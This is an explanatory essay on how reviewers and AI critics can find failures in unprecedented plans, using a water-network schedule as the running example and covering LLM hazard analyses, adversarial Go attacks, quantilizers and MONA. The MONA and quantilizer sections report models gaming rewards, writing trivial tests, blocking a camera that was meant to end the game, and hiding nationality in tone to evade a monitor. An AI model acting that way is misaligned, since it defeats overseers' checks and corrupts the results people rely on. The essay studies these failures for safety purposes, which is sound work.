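If people have no precedent showing how a plan might fail, other AI systems could suggest possible failures. In a war game, for example, an AI system could be the player who surprises the operators.

AI systems could search for a plan's failures in three ways. A language model can write a hazard analysis or a premortem from a description of the plan. A critic can raise objections to a particular plan and defend them if somebody disputes them. An optimiser can run the plan in a simulator thousands of times, changing the conditions until it finds some that make the plan fail.

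None of these needs a failure history for the plan itself. Reviewers don't have to trust the AI system either, because they can check its scenarios themselves. Someone who would never have thought of the stale water in main A could confirm the danger in a few minutes from the length of the pipe and the speed of the flow. A search that finds nothing is much less useful, since the plan may be sound or the system may have looked in the wrong places.

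### Language models as hazard analysts

Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on writing hazard analyses. Diemert and Weber (2023) ran an early experiment, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, using ChatGPT for part of an STPA of a water heater. They described the heater in short sentences and asked 78 questions, such as whether the controller could overheat the water by switching on the heater too early. Then they marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but useless, or wrong. They did this for three versions of the heater, adding valves and a heat exchanger to make it more complex.

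| Version of the heater | Answers with something useful | Answers with something wrong | Share of words that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11% |
| More complex | 20 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 16% |
| Most complex | 25 of 44 | 29 of 44 | 36% |

ChatGPT once answered that opening the inlet valve would not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although the incoming water would cool it. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to consider only the dangers they listed. In trials without that instruction, it raised others, such as the tank freezing. Reviewers of an unprecedented plan would want an AI system to raise dangers they had not listed.

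How people work with a model affects which failures it finds. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on an emergency braking system for cars and a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the unsafe control actions it identified with those in analyses published by human experts. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from a single request, it found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the experts had found. When experts took it through STPA step by step and checked each answer before asking the next question, it found everything on the published lists and more.

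That success has limits, since the step-by-step version needed the most time and skill. Improving on a published example is fairly easy, as Ladkin warned about STPA's own comparisons. The published analyses might also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, had a worse experience. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024), he gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. It began with component faults, such as a malfunction in the temperature control, although a hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the whole system. After 22 prompts and two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards. It never suggested that the satellite might expose people to radiation or toxic substances. Thomas estimates that a person would have taken about a tenth of the time, and says most of the wrong answers would have looked reasonable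 to someone without STPA training.

Thomas deliberately used simple prompts because others had proposed using ChatGPT that way. Models seem to do better on small, well-defined tasks than on a whole analysis. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) report that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone. But in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy from software that uses language models for separate STPA tasks.

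*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent program that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and kind of unsafe action. The language model must fill each entry with a hazard or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. But the model still draws the control structure, and if it leaves out the repair crew, the program will create no entries for them.

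Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself and counted how many of their 29 safety rules for such tools appeared in the result. A pair of strong models produced 26 of the rules, and a weaker pair produced 15. The count is rough because it relied on matching words, but it suggests that experiments from 2023 and 2024 understate what current models can do.

### Worksheets that look right

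Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure and temperature. Applying "reverse" to the night schedule would lead a team straight to the two mains.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A reviewer who judged a worksheet by how professional it looked would therefore accept many invalid scenarios. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures for people to follow, and they varied little.

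Reviewers lose time checking invalid scenarios. The system in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. If its rows were valid as often as those from Lee's models, between 38 and 74 of them would be valid. At ten minutes a row, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to check them all. The model's own risk ratings would be a poor guide to which rows to check first, because *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, reports that such ratings are inconsistent.

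Reviewers of a new combination most need help with interactions, and there is some evidence that models are weak at these. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), the models reliably noticed when a single reading passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised together. The night schedule could fail in a similar way if low pressure in a street, an open hydrant and a cross-connection, each tolerable alone, occurred together.

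Models also use records of past failures. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) reports that a language model covered 34 per cent of the causal chains behind faults in aircraft engines when it relied on its own knowledge, and 71 per cent when the researchers gave it an FMEA. The system in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) bases its scenarios on NASA's collection of aviation incident reports. Neither an FMEA nor a collection of reports would exist for a plan that nobody had tried.

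A plan without precedent can still contain dangers that people have recorded elsewhere. Qi and colleagues expect language models to be most useful for risks that are well known in general but that the analysts of a particular system overlook. A model trained on texts about waterworks, breweries and hospital plumbing might connect main A with what people in those fields know about standing water. This could help a lot, because somebody already knew of the mechanism in most of the failures described earlier. It would not help with the undiscovered chemical reaction, which nobody has written about.

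### When reviewers read the AI's list first

An AI-written list could also make reviewers worse at finding hazards. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from such a list search mainly within its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they think of that isn't on it. Managers may then shorten the review because the draft arrived so quickly. They have some reason to be tempted, since in NRIC's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) experts accepted an AI-written chapter of a nuclear safety analysis as a first draft, and the report expects such drafting to halve the effort of producing the document.

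Siddique illustrates the danger with a formula. Suppose the AI system finds a share a of the problems, and a reviewer working alone would find a share h. If reading the AI's list leaves the reviewer with a fraction r of their usual ability, together they find

a + (1 − a) × r × h

Siddique sets a at 65 per cent and h at 85 per cent, and his assumptions about distraction and lost time make r about 10 per cent. The pair then find 68 per cent of the problems, fewer than the reviewer would have found alone.

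He chose these values as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on r. A reviewer who kept all their ability would bring the total to 95 per cent, and the AI's list helps whenever r is above about two-thirds. Nobody knows the true value of r for safety reviews. The students and mechanics who saw shortened fault trees failed to account for most of what was missing, which suggests that r can be well below 1.

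Reviewers can avoid this with little effort by writing their own list first, as with a planner's fault tree, and then asking the model what they missed. With Siddique's figures, this raises the share of problems found from 85 to about 90 per cent, even if the reviewers reject some of the model's good suggestions.

### Critics that attack a plan

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk about OpenAI's work, describes a critic model that reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. More than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. This is good evidence that the critic is useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults the critic missed.

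The critic's makers have to choose how much it should report. A critic asked for every possible problem finds more real faults than one asked only for serious faults that a developer would certainly fix, but it also raises many more false alarms, and its comments are right less often. Trębacz suggests that a comment is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort of checking it plus the harm a mistaken comment could do. By that standard, a critic should raise many more doubtful objections to a plan that could poison a city than to a website.

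A critic that catches most failures can still be of little use if it raises too many false alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell from images of construction sites when a machine was in danger of striking a worker. On one set of images, one model, Qwen, flagged 93 per cent of the dangerous scenes but recognised only 11 per cent of the safe ones as safe. At those rates, if one scene in 20 were dangerous, the model would raise about 890 alarms per 1,000 scenes, of which about 47 would be real. It was mostly reacting to the presence of a worker and a machine, whatever the distance between them.

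A critic of pumping schedules might similarly object to every reversed main. The researchers checked for this by moving the worker or the machine within an otherwise identical scene. Reviewers could likewise give the critic two versions of a schedule that differ only in the suspected flaw. If the critic makes the same objection to both, it is probably not reacting to the flaw.

Even a correct objection can be hard to recognise. Trębacz says that she has several times dismissed the critic's comments on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that the comments were right. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to assess the critic's comments, and they also found it difficult to judge code they had not written. A reviewer of an AI-made plan would have the same difficulty.

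### Settling a disputed scenario

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each side has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's case. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can still follow an argument about it.

Suppose a critic objects that water will stand in the middle of main A for weeks, and the planner answers that customers along the main will draw it off. If the pipe is half a metre wide, the 3.1 kilometres of water that never reach either end amount to about 600 cubic metres. That water would be replaced in about two days if customers used 300 cubic metres a day, but in about twenty if they used 30. The reviewers can check how much customers use from the utility's meters, so they don't have to decide which system argues better.

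Existing data cannot settle some disputes. A critic might claim that months of flow reversals will weaken the joints of old iron pipes, and the planner might deny it. Nobody has reversed the flow in such pipes for months, and both arguments may sound expert. Reviewers who had to choose might prefer the more fluent one.

They could instead treat the dispute as unresolved and count the joints as a possible hazard until somebody measures them. This puts the burden of proof on the planner, which seems right when the possible harm is serious, but it would let a critic block any plan with an objection that nobody could test. A reasonable rule would require the critic to describe how the harm would occur and what the utility could measure to detect it. For the joints, that might be an increase in leakage from the reversed mains. Under this rule, reviewers would sometimes set aside a real danger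 because nobody knew how to detect it.

### Go programs that lost to bad players

The clearest case of a search finding weaknesses in a superhuman system comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people do. These attackers won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

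Adversarial programs trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it by luring it into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves. Their most famous method, the "cyclic" attack, exploits how badly KataGo judges groups of stones that form a ring. The cyclic attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had not trained against. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

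This is encouraging for reviewers, because weaker Go programs exposed a flaw in KataGo, and people could understand and repeat the result. It is also a warning about track records, since KataGo's success against ordinary opponents was poor evidence of how it would play in positions those opponents seldom create.

The weakness was much harder to repair than to find. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on hand-constructed positions, training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were again cyclic.

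A reviewer who asks a planner to fix a discovered failure should therefore run a new search afterwards, not just repeat the old scenario. Suppose an optimiser finds that opening a hydrant on one street at midnight lets dirty water into the main. If the planner delays the reversal on that street, a new search may find the same problem two streets away. The rule suggested earlier, which automatically returns to the old schedule when pressure is low, would cover the whole class of failures. The Go researchers had no such simple rule, because no gauge measures whether a group of stones is in danger.

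Unlike a Go program, which faces an opponent looking for its weakest point, a waterworks faces weather and customer demand that aren't aimed at its weaknesses. An optimiser might need 100,000 attempts to find a night on which the plan fails, and that night might never happen in practice, so reviewers have to judge how likely each failure is. Likelihood matters less if somebody might attack the network deliberately.

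The other difference is that KataGo chooses a new move after each move by its opponent. An attacker has fewer ways to exploit a fixed schedule, because its commands stay the same whatever happens. A planner that writes a new schedule every evening is closer to KataGo. Somebody could search for combinations of tank levels and power prices that lead it to write a dangerous schedule, even if every schedule it has written so far was safe.

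### Searching a simulated network

For the night schedule, an optimiser would vary conditions such as customers' demand, closed valves and open hydrants, searching for the lowest pressure in any street. Suppose trouble occurs only if a hydrant opens on one particular street out of 400, in one particular quarter of an hour out of 96, while one particular valve out of 50 is closed. That is one of 1,920,000 combinations, so 1,000 simulated nights with random conditions would have about a one in 1,900 chance of including it.

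An optimiser can do much better than chance if near misses have a measurable effect. If an open hydrant on that street lowers the pressure slightly more than one elsewhere, the optimiser tries the street again at other times and with other valves closed. If the pressure stays normal until all three conditions coincide, the optimiser has nothing to guide its search and does no better than chance.

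The larger problem is still that the simulator may leave out a mechanism such as sediment. The rules of Go are complete, so an attack that works in training also works in a real game, but an optimiser can't find a failure that the water model can't produce. It may also report failures caused by an error in the model. Reviewers can catch these by trying to reproduce them in a different simulator or by measuring the pressure on the real street, but when a mechanism is missing, they have no reported failure to check.

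One partial answer is to let the optimiser vary the conditions and also the model's uncertain numbers, such as the roughness of old pipes and how much they leak. Another is to ask a language model or a waterworks engineer what the simulator leaves out. A language model's training data probably covers sediment even if the simulator omits it, so the two kinds of search miss different failures.

A clean result is also weaker evidence that the plan is safe if the planner used the same simulator to choose it. The planner would already have discarded the schedules that failed there, so most remaining dangers would be ones the simulator does not show.

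### Shared blind spots

A planner and its critic may miss the same things. At OpenAI, the model that reviews code also writes much of it. Trębacz notes that it could write bad code that its reviewer fails to catch, and says that OpenAI tries to test for this. The risk grows if developers train a planner to satisfy its critic, because this can leave errors where the critic doesn't look, much as training on human approval can leave errors where people don't look.

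Using several models helps, but they can all fail on the same problems. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks* tested several language models on 104 problems about biological data. At least one model solved each of 94 problems, and all of the models failed on the other 10. These shared failures were clustered, with half of them on a single topic, comparing genetic sequences.

The effect on a review can be large. Suppose the reviewers of a plan think that there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and that each AI search would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time. One search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to

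(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the searches are independent, running more of them quickly brings the figure close to zero. In the last column of the table, each search still has a 60 per cent chance of success, but 30 per cent of serious flaws are invisible to every model.

| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a serious flaw, if the searches are independent | Chance of a serious flaw, if the models share blind spots |
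|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 7.0% |

If the AI systems searching for failures share blind spots, a second search adds a little and later ones add almost nothing. Approving a plan after ten searches that found no failures would be hardly safer than approving it after two, though ten would look more impressive.

Reviewers can reduce the overlap by choosing searchers that differ. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes a study of a radiotherapy tool in which physicists, engineers and software developers each picked a language model and questioned it separately, in their own way, to find failures that earlier studies had missed. Four brands of model may still have been trained on many of the same books and websites, so an optimiser, or a repair worker who has read none of them,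 may add more than a fifth model would.

Comparing the lists could show how much the searchers' findings overlap, but AI-written lists need careful matching. Tetteh and colleagues at first matched entries by their identifiers, so two models that used different names for the same controller appeared to disagree completely. Their improved method, which compared words, still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than one that compared meanings. Missed matches can greatly inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Two lists of 50 hazards each imply about 250 hazards in total if 10 match, but about 71 if 35 match.

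Reviewers could plant flaws to estimate how far to trust a search that finds none. They would put a known fault in each of 20 sound schedules and count how many the critic finds without being told where to look. If it finds 18, they have some reason to trust it with faults of that kind. But people can plant only faults that they already know, and most of these will be in books that the models have read. So the critic would probably find a smaller share of the faults that make a plan without precedent dangerous.

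## Keeping plans close to what has been tried

STPA, premortems and AI searches help reviewers work out how an unfamiliar plan could fail. People can also keep a planner's proposals familiar, so that fewer unknown failures arise. They can do this when choosing among plans, training the planner, deciding which parts of a plan to study, and putting a plan into practice.

### Drawing from the best human plans

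An AI system that always picks the plan with the highest score will tend to exploit whatever the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, proposed a milder system called the quantilizer.

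1. Somebody specifies a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as the chance that a human engineer would choose it.
2. The quantilizer ranks the plans by how well it expects them to meet the stated goal.
3. It keeps the best fraction, q, of the distribution. If q is 1 per cent, it keeps the best 1 per cent of human plans.
4. It draws one of those plans at random, and the plans that people choose more often come up more often.

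This puts a limit on hidden cost, meaning any harm that the stated goal does not count. Let p(a) be the base probability of plan a, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which can be any number from zero up. Keeping only the fraction q makes the plans inside it at most 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The quantilizer therefore chooses plan a with a probability Q(a) of at most p(a)/q. Adding up over all plans gives

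Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction q of the plans humans would ordinarily make, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary human plan. The proof doesn't depend on which plans are harmful or why, so the limit also covers harms nobody has thought of, which no hazard analysis can do.

Suppose human engineers are equally likely to write any of 1,000 pumping schedules, and one of them would poison customers for a reason nobody knows. A schedule written by the engineers then carries a 0.1 per cent risk of poisoning customers. With a q of 1 per cent, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten cheapest schedules. The risk is 10 per cent if the dangerous schedule is among those ten, and zero otherwise.

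| q | Upper limit on the risk, if ordinary human plans carry a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 100% (copying people) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100%, which is no limit |
| 0.0001% (one plan in a million) | No limit |

The limit therefore gives no useful protection when a planner's plans are as good as the best human plan in a million. It would return to 10 per cent only if the risk from ordinary plans were one in 10 million. By the rule of three, people would have to see about 30 million ordinary plans carried out without harm to be confident that the risk was that low.

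These limits are worst cases. But the cheapest schedules may be cheap because they keep less water in reserve, so reviewers shouldn't assume the real risk is close to the ordinary one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also objects that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

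### What the base distribution must be like

The limit is useful only if ordinary human plans do little hidden harm and there is evidence of that. If engineers had seen 300 human schedules run without a poisoning, the rule of three would put the risk below 1 per cent, and with a q of 1 per cent the limit would be 100 per cent. They would need about 3,000 such runs to support the figures in the table. A quantilizer still needs a track record, but a record for human plans in general is much easier to get than one for a particular new plan.

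The evidence has to count harms separately from benefits. Suppose half of the usual schedules improve the water and half spoil it, without anyone noticing, so that the average effect is zero. The cheapest 1 per cent might still all spoil it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the effects left out of its goal can be good or bad without limit.

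MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit applies to a whole plan chosen in one draw, and it can fail if the system draws again every night. Suppose engineers reverse main A on one night in 100, independently each night, and reversals do harm only if they happen three nights in a row. Any three consecutive nights would have a one in a million chance of harm. A quantilizer with a q of 10 per cent might reverse the main on one night in ten, which raises the chance to one in 1,000. That is 1,000 times the human risk, whereas a reviewer might have expected at most ten times. Drawing a schedule for the whole year at once would avoid this, but the planner could not adjust to the weather.

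The distribution also has to include the plans people want. If one engineer in 10,000 would propose the night schedule, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would choose it at most one time in 100. Lowering q to 0.01 per cent could make the schedule certain to be chosen, but it would also raise the limit on hidden harm to 10,000 times the human level.

Nobody has a list of all possible plans with their probabilities. Carey points out that developers have only examples of what people did and a model that roughly imitates them, so a real quantilizer may do worse than the proof guarantees. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem in a comment there. A utility could approximate a quantilizer by collecting 100 schedules from engineers and running the cheapest. If 0.1 per cent of such schedules are dangerous, the chance that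 the 100 include at least one dangerous schedule is just under 10 per cent.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks, each with a flawed goal. The system that maximised the goal gamed it every time. It scored points in a pinball game by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and it made a simulated robot lean forward until it fell over, because the goal rewarded leaning. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of people only on the robot task, with a q of 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. Carey's summary that quantilizers outperformed the alternatives is therefore too generous. The results are reasonable evidence that quantilizers avoid the worst failures of full optimisation, but weak evidence that they improve on people.

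### Rewarding steps that a person endorses

Developers can also limit what a planner learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they reward a system for results, and training strengthens the earlier steps that led to those results. The system can then learn a long strategy that nobody understands, including one that earns rewards by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, describes a training method in which later rewards don't strengthen earlier steps.

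For each step, the two kinds of training favour the action that makes one of these sums largest:

ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later. The overseer must not base it on what the action led to. A planner trained on this approval can still follow long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

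Suppose developers reward a water planner for low bills and clean samples. The planner moves a sampling point from the middle of main A to one end, and every later sample is clean. Ordinary training would make the planner more likely to repeat the move, because good results followed. Under MONA, an engineer rates the move when the planner makes it, and the planner gets little reward unless the engineer sees a good reason for the move.

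Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code scored well on these but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

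In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances doubtfully. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

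The last setting was a small grid on which a program pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was meant to end the game after one box. A program that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and score twice, but one that looked only one step ahead did not. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring the copy's decision. The cheating returned, because the model learned to steer the copy with its tone.

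These are small, artificial settings, chosen to make cheating possible, and MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A MONA system will also nearly always earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

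Training a planner on approval of each step need not limit it to human level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point on and training works perfectly. At each step, the system picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position to continue, which can be better than the action the expert would have chosen.

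Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In DeepMind's released data for the box game, a neural network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best version with a trained overseer also never cheated, but did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so his systems had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat. It is therefore unclear whether they would cheat with more training.

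MONA makes a planner's steps easier for reviewers to understand, but not necessarily more familiar. An engineer might readily approve reversing the flow in main A because the purpose is obvious. If the engineer didn't know that reversing the flow can stir up sediment, the planner would learn from that approval to reverse mains despite the risk.

### Grading each part by how new it is

The offshore oil industry has a more practical way to deal with novelty. As oil companies drilled in deeper water, their suppliers could no longer rely on well-known standards, according to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, responded with a procedure for technology qualification, which means gathering evidence that a new technology will work within stated limits.

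*Managing New Technology Risks* (Ahluwalia, 2018), a DNV presentation to chemical engineers, describes a system in which assessors grade each part of a design from 1 to 4, according to how new the technology is and how new its application is.

| | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known application | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited experience of the application | 2 | 3 | 4 |
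| New application | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Grade 1 means no new technical uncertainties, and grade 4 means demanding new technical challenges. Experts from the manufacturer, the customer and DNV then list how the parts could fail and choose a test or calculation for each serious failure. One of Ahluwalia's examples is a full-scale test of a nozzle with liquefied natural gas. In another, the designers remove a worrying set of plugs from the design.

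Reviewers can thus spend most of their time on the few parts that lack a record. The RAND study of process plants supports this, because the number of new steps was a good predictor of poor output. But the parts of the night schedule would get these grades:

| Part | Technology | Application | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps, valves and tanks | Proven | Known | 1 |
| Two reversed mains, if the application is "carrying water" | Proven | Known | 1 |
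| Two reversed mains, if it is "carrying water the other way" | Proven | New | 3 |
| The whole schedule | Proven | New | 3 |

An assessor who lists only equipment, and describes it in the usual terms, would give every part a 1 and let the schedule through with an ordinary review. The grading catches a new combination only if somebody lists the combination as an item or notices that a part is being used in a new way. The failure analysis that follows doesn't make up for this, because it also starts from parts that fail.

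Rules can prompt assessors to treat new uses of known parts as new. Guidance from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, counts "known products used in a new way" as new technology, which would make the reversed mains a 3. *Technology qualification*, a page by the rival certifier LRQA, says that LRQA's process examines the effects of combining new and existing technologies, but the page advertises a service and gives no results. Reviewers could also grade pairs of parts, asking whether anybody has run the two together in this way.

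DNV (2019) intends its procedure to make the list of failure modes "relevant and complete". Grading helps with relevance, but it can't show that the list is complete, for the same reason that an FMEA can't.

### Small steps from a proven design

A utility can also start from a schedule that works and change one thing at a time. Downer credits much of aviation's safety to manufacturers who change their designs this way. EirGrid's *Qualification Trial Process Proven Technology List* describes a similar practice on the Irish grid. The operator lets suppliers demonstrate unproven technology under real operating conditions, to find problems fitting it into the grid before anyone uses it on a large scale.

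Suppose the complete night schedule would save £600,000 a year, and the utility introduces it over four years.

| Year | Change | Saving that year | Saving given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pump at night, with the flow unchanged | £400,000 | £200,000 |
| 2 | Store more water | £480,000 | £120,000 |
| 3 | Reverse main A | £540,000 | £60,000 |
| 4 | Reverse the second main | £600,000 | £0 |

Phasing in the changes costs £380,000, about 16 per cent of what the full schedule would have saved in those four years. It would have cost £900,000 if the four changes had each been worth the same amount. In return, the engineers test a slightly larger combination each year, and if the water turns brown in the third year, they know where to look first. They can also stop after the second year and keep four-fifths of the saving without reversing any mains.

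Some plans have no safe halfway point. Nobody can build a quarter of a dam to see how it holds water, and reversing the flow in one water main but not the other might work worse than reversing both or neither. A planner limited to small steps will miss such designs, however good the designs are.

Small steps can also add up to a large departure, as they did for the bridge designers before Tacoma Narrows. Reviewers should therefore compare a plan with the most recent version that has a long record, as well as with last year's version. Each step has to stay in use long enough for any harm to appear, which might take decades for pipe joints.

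### How much a familiar plan can achieve

The closer a plan stays to precedent, the less a superhuman planner can add to it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an AI system's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will turn out well.

Much of a planner's value may lie in ordinary plans done well. Suppose human schedules cut a city's power bill by 10 per cent on average, and the savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The best 1 per cent of schedules would save about 21 per cent on average, and the best one in a million about 30 per cent. A quantilizer that switched from picking among the best 1 per cent to picking among the best one in a million would gain nine points, but the limit on its hidden harm would rise 10,000-fold. The safer setting gives more than half of the 20-point improvement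 over ordinary practice. A planner could also bring that improvement to thousands of small utilities that can't afford good engineers, and write a new schedule whenever prices change.

If a few rare plans are far better than all the others, a bell curve of plan quality understates how much is lost by staying close to tried plans. Such plans are more likely in well-explored fields like Go, or where no ordinary plan works, as with a disease that has no treatment. They seem less likely for waterworks.
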